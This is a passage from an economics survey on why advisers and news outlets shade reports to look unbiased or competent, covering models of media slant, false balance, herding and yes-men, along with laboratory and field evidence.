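In one equilibrium, each group has its own outlet, which slants toward that group's prior just as a monopolist would. Readers choose their group's outlet because they expect it to guide them well, not because they enjoy being agreed with. A reader who believes in R expects few L signals, so she thinks an outlet that hides some of them will rarely mislead her. In the running example without feedback, she expects a normal outlet slanted toward R to guide her correctly 77.9% of the time. A reader from the other group expects the same outlet to guide her correctly 69.5% of the time, slightly less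 than the 70% she would expect if she ignored the news.

The model also has equilibria in which nobody reads slanted news. If an outlet has equal numbers of readers from both groups, any report will impress one half and disappoint the other. The outlet then gains nothing by agreeing with either group, and the possibility of feedback is enough to keep it honest. Both outlets may have mixed audiences, or one honest outlet may attract everybody while the other slants its reports but has no readers. The model doesn't determine which outcome a real market will reach, but it does imply that with enough feedback, even outlets with one-sided audiences will be honest.

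### What if readers like to hear that they are right?

A rival theory starts from what readers enjoy. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that people dislike news that conflicts with their beliefs, although they also dislike heavy slant. Suppose that the data show d, say about the state of the economy, and that all readers believe b. A newspaper without competitors will then report

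n = [φ / (χ + φ)]b + [χ / (χ + φ)]d

where φ now stands for the readers' taste for confirmation and χ for their dislike of slant. If the two are equally strong, the newspaper reports a figure halfway between the data and what its readers already thought.

Adding a second newspaper doesn't reduce slant. If readers all believe the same thing, both newspapers slant exactly as much as a single newspaper would, and competition only lowers the price. If readers disagree, competition can increase the slant. When readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a single newspaper will slant toward the middle, provided that the spread isn't too wide for it to serve everyone. Two newspapers will slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, beyond the beliefs of even their most extreme readers, because newspapers that differ more can charge more without losing readers to each other.

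Mullainathan and Shleifer see one benefit when two newspapers slant their coverage toward readers with different beliefs. The newspapers in their model leave facts out but never invent them, so a conscientious reader who reads both can put the whole story together. Most people who read only one are no better informed as a result. They conclude that accuracy depends more on differences of belief among readers than on competition itself.

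In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers who want only information get unslanted news, even from a monopolist. This can be reconciled with Gentzkow and Shapiro's result because the two models differ in what an outlet can promise. Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers announce how they will slant the news before they see the data, and then keep to it. A newspaper that could commit itself in this way would not need to impress readers by agreeing with them.

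The theories led to different advice about Al Jazeera, which American officials accused of anti-American bias. Gentzkow and Shapiro recommended making more alternative news available in local languages because they thought competitors would discipline the existing channels. Mullainathan and Shleifer urged caution because they thought a new Western channel would mostly attract people who already sympathised with it, and Al Jazeera might respond by becoming more extreme.

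Which theory is right depends largely on how readers react when a competitor exposes an omission. Someone who reads a left-wing newspaper because she thinks it accurate should trust it less when she learns that it suppressed a story about a corrupt Democrat, but someone who reads it to avoid such stories has no reason to be disappointed. In their 2008 essay, Gentzkow and Shapiro accept that both kinds of reader exist. They doubt that competition from CNN would do much to moderate the talk-show host Rush Limbaugh, whose listeners didn't expect balance, but they think competition does deter outright distortion and the omission of major facts. During the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal of the 1870s, Republican newspapers first dismissed the charges against mostly Republican congressmen as lies, but eventually reported as many of the key facts as Democratic newspapers did, presumably because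 their readers would have found out anyway.

In *Matthew Gentzkow, Winner of the 2014 Clark Medal*, Shleifer (2015) later called his competitors' assumption about readers "more subtle, and perhaps more plausible" than his own.

### What the evidence can distinguish

Both theories predict that outlets will agree with their audiences, so examples of agreement don't help us choose between them. In the 2000 presidential election, almost 90% of endorsing newspapers in the poorest quarter of American states backed George W. Bush, who won nearly 60% of the two-party vote there. In the richest quarter, less than 55% backed him, and he won just over 40%. Gentzkow and Shapiro also cite a 1938 account of southern newspaper editors who personally opposed lynching but wrote editorials that condoned it, because their papers depended on the goodwill of people who approved. These editors were pandering,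 but readers could just as easily have punished them for being disagreeable as for seeming inaccurate. Psychological evidence that people rate congenial sources more highly also fits both theories.

Gentzkow and Shapiro look for cases in which feedback or competition varies. Weather forecasters, for example, get feedback within a day. Studies from 1977 and 1984 found that when forecasters gave a 20% chance of rain or snow, it followed about 20% of the time, and that their temperature ranges were also nearly exact. This fits the model but is a weak test of it. People plan their days around the forecast and may have little desire for a comforting one, so a theory based on readers' tastes could also predict honest forecasts.

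Sports are a better test, because fans have strong wishes but often little at stake. Mullainathan and Shleifer expected local newspapers to support local teams. Gentzkow and Shapiro examined the *New York Times* sports editors' predictions for American football games from 1994 to 2000, and estimated how much more often the editors picked each team than the betting odds would suggest. By this measure, the editors favoured one New York team, the Giants, more than the average team and the other, the Jets, less. A similar analysis of six *Boston Globe* experts from 1983 to 1994 found that they favoured the local Patriots somewhat more than the average team, but not more than many others. These results suggest that writers resist pleasing their readers when the game's result will show whether they were right. They don't show that sports pages are free of slant, because a newspaper can still cheer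 for the local team in its match reports.

Stock analysts also seem to be more careful when others can check them. Their forecasts of company earnings are less optimistic when earnings are more predictable, when the announcement is near and when more analysts cover the company. However, one of the studies behind these findings proposes that analysts flatter companies to get private information. If so, feedback may be restraining them, but they want to please the company's managers, not the investors who read the forecasts.

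For competition, Gentzkow and Shapiro used a record of local television news in the 30 days before the 2000 election. It covered 74 stations in 58 of the 60 largest American media markets, and gave the number of seconds for which each station let viewers hear Bush and his opponent, Al Gore, speak. They measured a station's bias as

(Bush's share of the two candidates' speaking time − ½)²

This measure is 0 if the candidates got equal time and 0.25 if only one of them was heard. They averaged it across the stations in each market and compared markets with different numbers of local news broadcasts.

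Each additional broadcaster was associated with a 0.0057 reduction in bias (standard error 0.0025). That is about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly the difference between splitting the candidates' airtime 60–40 and splitting it 57–43. The estimate stayed between 0.0057 and 0.0064 after controlling for region, population and income, and it also held after adjusting for the total time stations gave the candidates. With all the controls, it was only just statistically significant.

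The result counts against the idea that more competitors make each outlet more partisan, but it only modestly supports the reputation model. Markets with more stations may differ in ways the controls miss. More importantly, the measure treats any departure from equal time as bias, whichever candidate benefits. The model predicts that stations lean toward what their viewers believe, but the comparison doesn't test whether the candidate who got more time was the local favourite.

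Some historical evidence supports the other side. Shleifer recounts later research on early twentieth-century American newspapers, which found that rival papers took different political positions partly to avoid competing for the same readers and advertisers.

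## When does looking unbiased require agreeing with the audience?

Agreeing with the audience makes an adviser look unbiased unless the audience expects biased advisers to agree with it more often than unbiased ones do. Morris left out the audience's prior leaning by making both states equally likely, while Gentzkow and Shapiro left out the suspicion of bias. An adviser who faces both has to consider what the audience believes and which way it thinks biased advisers lean.

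Suppose that an audience is 80% sure that L is true and R is false. Half of all sources are unbiased, get a signal that is right 75% of the time, and report it truthfully. The other half are biased and always back their own side. An unbiased source will then report L 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) and R 35% of the time. The effect of each report on a source's reputation for being unbiased, which starts at 50%, depends on which side the biased sources are on:

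| Biased sources | Reputation after report L | Reputation after report R |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly between L and R | 57% | 41% |
| All favour R | 100% | 26% |
| All favour L, to flatter the audience | 39% | 100% |

These numbers are invented, and they show only the incentive to shade a report. They don't describe an equilibrium, because unbiased sources would respond to the incentive and the audience would then interpret their reports differently.

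In the first row, agreeing makes a source look unbiased because unbiased sources report L 65% of the time and biased ones only 50%. In the second, the audience's prior and its suspicion of bias both give the source a reason to report L. In the third, the audience suspects flattery, so a source can look unbiased by disagreeing.

More generally, reporting L helps a source's reputation whenever biased sources report L less often than unbiased ones do, which with these numbers is less than 65% of the time. A stronger prior raises this threshold, but never above 75%, because even if L were certain, unbiased sources would still get the wrong signal a quarter of the time. So if more than three quarters of biased sources are flatterers, agreeing with the audience hurts a source's reputation however sure the audience is.

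Feedback changes the first row more than the second. If the biased sources are evenly split and the audience learns the truth, a correct report raises a source's reputation to 60% and a wrong one lowers it to 33%, whichever side the report favoured. That may still not be enough to make the source report its signal honestly. If it shares the audience's prior, it still thinks L is 57% likely after signal R, so L remains the safer report. If its signals were right 90% of the time, it would do better to report R. In the second row, a source's reputation falls to 43% even when it correctly reports R, as in Morris's model.

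### When biased advisers give the respectable answer

What the audience infers from a report depends on what biased advisers report, which may differ from the answer they favor. In Chen and Ishida's model of deliberate political incorrectness, so many bad advisers report 0, the respectable answer, to pass for honest ones that 0 becomes the suspicious answer. A good adviser may then do better to report 1. Chen and Ishida call this a form of contrarianism that depends on the conformity of the bad advisers.

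Looking unbiased can't require agreeing with the audience when there are only two decisions. On the last decision, good advisers and always-honest ones behave identically, so the audience trusts them equally. If reporting 1 on the first decision improved a good adviser's reputation, it would improve a bad adviser's too. The bad adviser would then always report 1, since that would also get him the action he wants, and the report would no longer distinguish good advisers from bad ones. With three decisions, a reputation for always being honest brings benefits sooner than a reputation for being good, so a patient good adviser and a less patient bad one may choose differently.

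### Why the middle is safe

If the audience in the first row had no opinion about L and R, either report would leave a source's reputation at 50%, and an unbiased source would have no reputational reason to lie. This is why an unbiased source can report honestly in Morris's model when the audience is equally worried about two opposite biases. But Morris warns that this result depends heavily on there being only two signals. With more, he expects messages to cluster in the middle, as in the economist Douglas Bernheim's 1994 model of conformity. In that model, as Chen and Ishida describe it, people's preferences range between two extremes that others look down on, and moderates with somewhat different preferences all adopt the same standard behaviour to avoid being taken for extremists.

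Suppose an adviser can also report that the evidence is mixed. Unbiased advisers find it mixed, in favour of L, or in favour of R a third of the time each. Biased advisers, half of them on each side, never call it mixed. A report of mixed evidence therefore proves that an adviser is unbiased, while a report of L or R lowers her reputation for being unbiased from 50% to 40%. This gives her a reason to call the evidence mixed even when it is clear.

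### False balance in the news

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro 2016) explains it as a way for journalists to avoid seeming to take sides. In the model, a journalist knows what the science shows and a voter doesn't. The evidence either settles a question or supports both sides equally. Two interest groups want opposite policies, and if the evidence contradicts one group's position, that group can pay to produce a claim that the voter can't tell from a fact. Some journalists are "captured" and always report only the side they favour. A voter who suspects that a journalist is captured will pay less for her next report.

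Since captured journalists never report both sides, a two-sided report proves that a journalist isn't captured. A journalist who cares about her reputation will therefore include an opposing claim whenever somebody supplies one. Interest groups know this, and a group that has settled evidence against it can use a two-sided report to get a policy halfway between the extremes instead of the one it likes least. If nearly all journalists guard their reputations this way, the group will produce a claim whenever doing so costs less than half of what it has at stake, and the voter will then learn nothing from a fully informed journalist.

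Better science may not make the voter better informed. Shapiro finds that when the groups contest only some of the settled evidence, they respond to a rise in the share of questions science can settle by contesting more of that evidence, just enough to offset the gain.

More careful wording doesn't solve the problem either. In 1998 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that 1997 had been the warmest year of the century, and added in a subheading that some people remained sceptical. Shapiro points out that it could have called the sceptics retired scientists, which would have been accurate and more informative. But a newspaper with an environmentalist agenda would also have described them that way, to discredit them. He proves that in a version of the model without interest groups, the journalist can lead the voter to at most two different beliefs, however many messages are available. If there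 were three, captured journalists would always choose one of the extremes, and all other journalists would choose the middle.

When the voter already leans toward one answer, the result looks like the pandering in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model but has a different cause. The interest group that favors that answer gains more from a two-sided report, because the voter then falls back on his prior. If captured journalists are rare and claims are cheap, this group always contests evidence against its side, so journalists who guard their reputations never give the voter a one-sided report against his prior view. These journalists would include the other group's claims just as readily, but that group has less reason to pay for them.

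Shapiro proposes that journalists disclose their politics, which follows the same logic as the table above. If everyone knows that a journalist is a Republican, she can report that climate change is real without anyone thinking that Greenpeace has captured her. Disclosure helps only when the evidence goes against her known leaning, since she still has a reason to hedge a report that favours it. News organisations commonly forbid such disclosure. The *New York Times* ethics handbook warned staff that readers might attribute a bumper sticker on the family car to them. Shapiro suggests that readers may take a journalist's willingness to declare her politics as a sign that she is captured.

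A rule that forces journalists to report every available claim stops captured journalists from hiding inconvenient facts, but it also guarantees that manufactured claims reach the public. In the model, the rule makes the voter better off if claims cost more than half of what the groups have at stake, and worse off if they cost less.

### Does climate coverage fit?

American coverage of climate change was balanced for a long time. Shapiro cites a study of television news from 1995 to 2004 in which 69% of the reports on human-caused climate change gave roughly equal attention to competing views. Interest groups also tried to promote opposing views. A leaked 1998 memo by a representative of the American Petroleum Institute proposed recruiting five scientists for media work and measuring success partly by the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science.

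These facts don't show why journalists cooperated. It probably wasn't because they were unsure of the science themselves. In a survey of climate journalists in five countries, only 14% thought that sceptics had important alternative viewpoints, yet more than a third thought that the media should treat them equally. This is good evidence that journalists give space to views they don't believe, but weaker evidence that they do so for fear of looking captured, because a journalist who sincerely valued fairness could give the same answers. Shapiro also cites a laboratory study in which readers found a news organisation more credible when its article gave both sides of a controversy, so the reputational reward seems real.

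The coverage may have affected what people believed. Americans who read a newspaper every day were 18 percentage points more likely than others to know which party controlled the House of Representatives, but hardly more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming. In Germany, 2% of press articles on climate change mentioned sceptical scientists and 60% of the public attributed rising temperatures to human activity, compared with 24% and 36% in the United States. Public opinion could instead have shaped the coverage, but American journalists were also nearly twice as likely as German ones to define objectivity in politics as fairly expressing each side's position. This suggests that the difference in reporting wasn't specific to climate change.

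The German comparison covers only four countries, and Shapiro calls his evidence "only suggestive". He also acknowledges that a model in which voters may never learn anything goes too far, since Americans eventually accepted that smoking causes cancer. The model is more plausible as an explanation of why such learning is slow.

### How real audiences judge bias

In Shapiro's main model, the voter starts with no opinion, which is partly why the middle position is so safe. Partisans may not see that position as neutral. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, showed 48 undergraduates two purported studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and they reported moving further apart.

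Later researchers found stronger support for the first finding than for the second. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people judged essays on controversial issues with substantial bias. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that mixed evidence seldom pushes people from a moderate position to an extreme one. The first finding matters more for an adviser's reputation because she can lose credibility with people whose opinions haven't changed.

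In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) asked students directly about bias, rather than about the quality of research as in the death penalty experiment. They showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut. Each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side and would turn neutral viewers against that side. A report that takes a middle position can therefore look unbiased to a neutral audience but biased to partisans on both sides.

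YouGov (2025) asked 2,211 American adults about 52 news sources and calculated each one's net trust, the percentage who found it trustworthy minus the percentage who found it untrustworthy. Net trust in CNN was 80 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and net trust in Fox News was 76 points higher among Republicans. Both parties trusted the Weather Channel, which was the most trusted source overall. That fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's view of feedback, though weather forecasts also give partisans little to disagree about.

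The survey can't show that people trust these outlets because they agree with them. An outlet's recent users trusted it, on average, 55 points more than Americans in general did, but as YouGov notes, people also tend to avoid news they don't trust. Someone who calls an outlet untrustworthy may also mean either that it is biased or that it is careless.

### How a small bias becomes a large difference in trust

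Partisans could disagree this much without being very biased themselves. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) models people who never learn the truth about the issues in the news and have to judge sources by their own reasoning. These people know their reasoning is unreliable, but they wrongly believe it has no political slant.

Let a be the accuracy of a person's reasoning, meaning its correlation with the truth, and let b be its bias, meaning its correlation with the conservative position once the truth is taken into account. A source's accuracy α and bias β have the same definitions. After comparing many reports with her own conclusions, the person's trust in the source, which is her estimate of its accuracy, settles at

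trust = α + bβ / a

A person trusts a source the right amount if either of them is unbiased, but too much if both are biased in the same direction. This error is larger when the person's reasoning is less accurate.

Suppose a slightly conservative reader's reasoning has an accuracy of a = 0.2 and a conservative bias of b = 0.1. One source is unbiased and has an accuracy of 0.6. Another has an accuracy of only 0.4 and a conservative bias of 0.5. Her conclusions have a correlation of 0.12 with the first source's reports and 0.13 with the second's. She knows that even a perfect source would have a correlation of only 0.2 with her conclusions, so she divides both figures by 0.2. Her trust is then 0.60 for the unbiased source and 0.65 for the slanted one. A liberal reader with an equal and opposite bias would trust the slanted source at only 0.15. If the conservative reader's reasoning were more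 accurate, with a = 0.5, she would trust the slanted source at 0.50 and prefer the unbiased one.

The model also produces something like the hostile media effect. Suppose readers know which position on each issue is the conservative one. A conservative reader notices that her own conclusions tend to favour that position, and since she thinks her reasoning is unbiased, she infers that conservatives are usually closer to the truth. An unbiased source then seems to her to lean left. With the numbers above, she perceives its bias as −0.35, while a liberal reader perceives it as +0.35. Gentzkow and colleagues prove that this happens for any unbiased source with some accuracy, under conditions that keep the readers' observations consistent with their beliefs.

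Gentzkow and colleagues show that reading more diverse sources can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or increase it. It doesn't necessarily help, because readers judge every source by the same slanted reasoning. Competition can also increase slant. With equal numbers of liberal and conservative readers, a monopolist chooses to be accurate and unbiased, but when many outlets can enter, some slant their reports toward each side to win its trust. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's earlier model, rivals reduced slant by revealing the truth, but in this one readers never observe the truth, so they have to judge a rival's correction like any other report.

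This theory explains how trust could diverge, but it doesn't measure how much of the actual divergence it accounts for. Its central assumption is that people are unaware of their own bias. Gentzkow and colleagues support this assumption with psychological research and show that the main results hold even if people allow for a small bias in themselves.

The same blindness makes flattery harder to detect. The conservative reader perceives the slanted source's bias as only 0.20, when it is 0.5. Such an audience may know that some advisers flatter people but not suspect those who flatter it. If so, an adviser who wants to look unbiased will usually do better to agree with the audience.

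## How does this differ from herding by advisers who want to look competent?

Advisers often agree with their audience, whether they want to look unbiased or competent, but a remedy for one motive may do nothing about the other. Economists mostly discuss the competence motive as a cause of herding. Under Bikhchandani and Sharma's (2001) definition, an investor herds if she would have invested on her own judgement but decides not to when she learns that others have not invested.

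Advisers can herd without pandering. If ten well-informed people have turned an investment down, an eleventh may reasonably decide that together they know more than she does. She panders only if she copies them for the sake of her reputation.

### Why dissent can look like incompetence

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their standing in the job market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, skilled managers tend to receive the same information, while the rest receive only noise, so two managers who disagree are less likely to be skilled.

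Suppose that Anna and then Ben advise on an investment that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Each has a 50% chance of being able, and neither knows whether they are. All able advisers get the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and everyone else's signal is a coin toss. Anna predicts success, but Ben's signal points to failure. The two signals cancel out, so Ben still thinks the chances are even. If the audience expects him to report honestly, his reputation for competence will end up as follows:

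| | If Ben is right | If Ben is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben agrees with Anna | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Ben contradicts Anna | 53% | 13% | 33% |

Ben is equally likely to be right whether he agrees with Anna or not, but agreeing is much safer for his reputation. If they are wrong together, the audience may think that both are able and that the evidence was misleading. If he is wrong alone, he looks incompetent. Being right alone hardly helps him, and if able advisers were right only 70% of the time, it would lower his reputation to 47%. So an adviser can lose reputation by being right even when nobody suspects her of bias.

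Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers' errors to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually doesn't. If able advisers made their errors independently, Ben's reputation would be 62% if he was right and 29% if he was wrong, whatever Anna had said. He would have no reason to prefer either report, but only because the investment started out at exactly 50–50. If everyone had initially given it a 60% chance of success, Ben would still give it 60% after his signal and Anna's cancelled out. He would agree with Anna because that gave him the better chance of being right, and the audience would learn nothing from his report. With enough advisers in a row, this kind of herding is certain to start eventually.

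This can also lose the client money. Suppose the investment gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. At a 60% chance of success, it loses 0.2 on average, and a client who could see both signals would not invest. Ben recommends it anyway, because the client will judge him on whether he predicted the result correctly, not on whether the investment was worth making.

### Reporting what the boss thinks

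Anna's opinion was public, but an adviser may also try to guess an opinion that nobody has announced. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) studies workers whose pay depends on their supervisor's own assessment of their work. A supervisor who can't check a worker's findings against the facts can still compare them with what he believes. If those beliefs are at all accurate, careful work will agree with them more often than careless work, so rewarding agreement encourages effort. But it also encourages the worker to find out what the supervisor thinks and report that.

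The firm can't easily remove this temptation, because it comes from the same incentives that make the worker put in effort. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. He also expects the problem to make firms centralise more decisions, presumably because a supervisor gains little by asking workers who only repeat his own opinion.

A yes man and an adviser who herds on the common view both want to look competent, but the yes man's reports follow his boss's opinion even when few others share it.

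### Why checking reports doesn't ensure full honesty

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a news outlet reports honestly if it is sure that its audience will learn the truth, but the outlet can receive only two possible signals. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) let the strength of an expert's evidence vary. They found that she will generally not report all of it truthfully, even though the audience always learns the truth.

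Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster's own data point to 6%. She knows the data are imperfect, so her best guess is 4%. Able forecasters have data that prove close to the truth, so she would like the audience to think her data pointed to 4%. If it takes her at her word, she will say "4%". An audience that realizes this will infer from "4%" that her data pointed to 6%. She must then say "3%" to make it think they pointed to 4%, and the audience will adjust again. The same problem arises with any exact number. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model, the expert can at best convey whether her evidence points up or down, but not how strongly, so the audience learns less about both the economy and her ability.

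They do find an exception. The expert can report her evidence exactly if every outcome seems equally likely beforehand and her errors are symmetrical. Their paper opens with a remark from an encyclopaedia that economists predict the direction of events better than their size. The model could explain this, though economists may simply not know the size.

Some experts protect themselves by being less specific. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, compares a simple rule, such as "have the treatment", with a rule that adds a condition, such as "have it if you develop these symptoms". The condition is informative only if the expert is competent, so the client learns something about the expert from whether it succeeds or fails. The client doesn't know which conditions might matter, so they can't blame the expert for leaving one out.

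In one of Davies's numerical examples, the expert starts with a 25% reputation for competence. The simple rule is right half the time and leaves his reputation unchanged. The conditional rule is right 60% of the time, but his reputation rises to 37.5% if it works and falls to 6% if it doesn't. Suppose he loses his job if his reputation falls at all. Recommending the conditional rule then carries a 40% risk of dismissal, and he will recommend the simple rule instead if his job is worth more than a quarter as much to him as the client's making the right choice. But an expert who gains at least as much from a rise in reputation as he loses from an equal fall will always give the better advice.

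### When competent advisers want to disagree

Ben's problem was that he didn't know whether he was able. An adviser who has good reason to think she is able can trust her own signal, and others know this. Contradicting the common view is therefore a sign of confidence, so less able advisers may do it too. Economists call this anti-herding.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment gives a condition under which some advisers contradict their predecessors instead of herding. Suppose half of all advisers are able, able advisers share the same signal, and some "promising" advisers have private but imperfect evidence that they are able. If promising advisers are less than two-thirds likely to be able, an adviser who speaks after another always agrees. Above two-thirds, promising advisers report their own signals, and some unpromising ones contradict their predecessors just to seem promising. The cutoff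 falls to about 60% if able advisers' signals are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Both outcomes are inefficient, because advisers make too little use of their own information below the cutoff and some make too much use of it above.

In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), Prendergast and Stole describe a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, she exaggerates how much her new information has taught her. Later, she becomes reluctant to change course because that would suggest she had been wrong before. Gilat Levy's *Anti-herding and Strategic Consultation* (2004) shows that decision makers who know their own ability may contradict the prior too often, to signal that they didn't need to rely on it.

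An adviser who wants to look competent misreports by conforming when she knows little about her own ability, but she may dissent too much when she knows a lot about it.

### The two motives compared

| | Adviser who wants to look unbiased | Adviser who wants to look competent |
|---|---|---|
| What does the audience doubt? | Whether she has a stake in the answer | Whether her information is accurate |
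| Which way do her reports bend? | Away from the answer that the suspected bias favours | Usually toward the likelier answer, or the one a colleague or boss believes; sometimes away from it, if she is confident of her ability |
| Does being right restore her reputation? | Not fully, if she gave the suspect answer | Usually, though less so if she contradicted a colleague |
| Does it help if her evidence improves? | It reduces the penalty for a correct but suspect answer, but only infallible evidence removes it | Yes, once the evidence is strong enough to change her own mind |
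| Which remedy fits? | Removing or disclosing her stake, or letting her prove what she knows | Checking reports against outcomes, or collecting them before advisers hear one another's |

Gentzkow and Shapiro's news outlet is an example of herding to look competent, although its reports may look partisan. If most people in a town are conservative, an outlet that only wants to look accurate will lean conservative, and a visitor may blame the owner's politics. Requiring the owner to disclose those politics wouldn't reduce the slant, because the readers in the model never doubted his motives, but checking the stories would. Morris's adviser is instead suspected of bias, and checking her advice doesn't clear her, though proof that she had no stake in it would.

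### A laboratory test of the competence motive

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the competence motive at Bocconi University using balls with a coloured core inside a coloured shell. The core represented the truth, and a player called the reporter could see only the shell. Each ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns. In the informative urn, the shell's colour always matched the core's, while in the other it was unrelated to the core's.

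The reporter told a second player, the evaluator, what colour the shell was. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was more accurate. The players changed partners at random over 64 rounds.

Blue cores made up 60% of the balls in some rounds and 80% in others. A reporter with a blue shell had to report blue, but one with an orange shell could report either colour. When 60% of cores are blue, an orange shell leaves only a 33% chance of a blue core, so a reporter whom the evaluator trusts does better by truthfully reporting orange. When 80% are blue, the chance is still 57%, so she does better by reporting blue.

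After some practice, reporters planned to misreport orange shells 51% of the time when 60% of cores were blue, and 63% of the time when 80% were. The difference is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but smaller than the theory suggests. About 41% of the reporters mostly lied in both conditions, 30% were mostly honest in both, and only 15% switched as the theory predicts for a reporter whom evaluators trust. Lying in both conditions fits an equilibrium in which evaluators expect lies, but honesty in both does not. Meloso and colleagues suggest that the mostly honest reporters disliked lying.

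When a "blue" report proved wrong, evaluators judged the reporter too harshly, especially when 80% of cores were blue. Such a report might have come from a poorly informed reporter or from a well-informed one who lied. Lies were more common in the 80% condition than in the 60% condition, so evaluators should have been more forgiving there. Given how reporters actually behaved, the chance that the reporter was well informed was 40% in the 60% condition and 44% in the 80% condition, but evaluators' estimates averaged 35% and 30%. Meloso and colleagues find that this pattern fits people who mistake accuracy for honesty.

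The mistake encouraged honesty by increasing the penalty for wrong reports. But even in the 80% condition, where the mistake was strongest, lying still earned reporters about 10 more points than honesty on the evaluator's 100-point scale. In the 60% condition, honesty earned only about 2 more points than lying, which may be why so many reporters weren't honest.

Trust made more difference. Other reporters faced a computer programmed to treat them as always honest and apply Bayes' rule. In the 60% condition, they told the truth about two-thirds of the time, 17 percentage points more often than reporters who faced people. In the 80% condition, the computer made no significant difference, as the theory predicts. When the computer started with no presumption of honesty and learned from experience, reporters behaved just as they did with human evaluators.

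The experiment gives good evidence that people shade their reports to look well informed, and that they do so more when one answer is more likely from the start. It couldn't measure how often people anti-herd, because the rules allowed reporters to lie only toward the more likely colour.

### Wanting the advice to be accepted

An adviser may also distort a recommendation for reasons unrelated to her reputation. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an adviser who agrees with her client about which project is best but, unlike him, gets nothing if he rejects them all. They also call this distortion pandering, but the client is judging the project, not the adviser.

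In one example, project one is worth either 1 or 7 and project two either 4 or 6, with each value equally likely. Only the adviser knows the actual values. If she always recommends the better project, project one is worth 7 when she recommends it, while project two is worth 5 on average when she recommends it. A client who can get 5.2 by doing nothing would therefore accept project one and reject project two.

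The adviser therefore sometimes recommends project one when it is worth 1 and project two is worth 4, which is bad for both her and the client. In equilibrium, she does this in a third of such cases. Because she recommends project two more selectively, its average value when recommended rises to exactly 5.2. The client then accepts project two one time in four when she recommends it. At that rate, an adviser whose projects are worth 1 and 4 expects to get 1 from either recommendation, so she has no reason to lie more or less often.

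The adviser leans toward project one because it looks better once she has recommended it. Its average value is lower than the other project's, 4 against 5, so she isn't simply telling the client what he already favours. If doing nothing were worth less than 5 to him, he would accept either recommendation and she could be honest. If it were worth more than 5.5, he would accept neither.

Chung and Harbaugh tested this motive alongside one closer to Morris's in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*. At Indiana University, 80 undergraduates played consultants and clients. Each consultant knew which of two projects was good, and earned money only if the client chose either project over an outside offer of random value. When the projects were equally attractive and paid the consultant equally, consultants recommended the wrong one about 10% of the time. When a good project B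 was worth only half as much to the client as a good project A, they falsely recommended A 62% of the time and B 3%.

In another treatment, half the consultants earned twice as much if the client chose A, and clients didn't know which ones. The biased consultants falsely recommended A 56% of the time. The unbiased ones falsely recommended B 51% of the time, and A only 13% of the time. They falsely recommended B more often as they gained experience, presumably because they noticed that clients distrusted recommendations of A.

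The clients didn't seem to realise that unbiased consultants were lying as well. They accepted 72% of recommendations of B, when about 66% would have been best. With only four sessions to compare, this gap could be chance.

The unbiased consultants shifted their advice in the direction Morris predicts, but they were trying to make a sale, not to protect their influence over later decisions. The experiment therefore supports his account of how a suspected bias distorts honest people's advice, but it doesn't test whether they would accept a loss now in order to be believed later.

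### How to tell the motives apart

The two motives are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. Suppose a regulator expects a new drug to work but suspects that the manufacturer is paying some of the reviewers. A reviewer who wants to look competent will be tempted to report success even if her data are disappointing, while one who wants to look unbiased will be tempted to report failure even if her data are good. An investigator who could compare the reports with the data would know which motive was stronger.

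When both motives would lead reviewers to give the same advice, an investigator has to change the conditions to tell the motives apart. Proof that the reviewers have no stake in the drug should make them more honest if they feared looking biased, but not if they feared looking incompetent. Checking their advice against patients' results sooner should help mainly if they feared looking incompetent. If reviewers stop agreeing with one another once they have to submit their reports separately, they were probably herding.

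Anonymity should weaken an adviser's wish to look competent or unbiased, but not the wish to have a recommendation accepted. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, the consultants were anonymous and met each client only once in each treatment, yet many of them still lied. The wish to have a recommendation accepted should disappear if the client has to choose one of the projects on offer, because the adviser no longer has to persuade the client to choose a project at all.

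## Do long relationships or hard evidence remove the problem?

A long relationship can either weaken or strengthen an adviser's reason to lie in order to appear unbiased. Morris found this by repeating his two-decision game forever, with a new question each time. An adviser who stays for years has many chances to show that she is unbiased, so an honest one will eventually earn a good reputation. But a patient adviser may want that reputation sooner, because what she loses by lying once is small compared with the benefits over an endless future.

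If bad advisers are so impatient that they always report 1, an audience that strongly suspects an adviser will almost ignore her 1s until she reports a 0, which proves that she is good. A good adviser who reports honestly will do this the first time she gets signal 0. The two signals are equally likely, so if she gets signal 1 today and reports it, she will on average send only one more 1 that is almost ignored before then. Falsely reporting 0 today would make the audience believe that later 1, but the audience would also believe today's lie and act on it.

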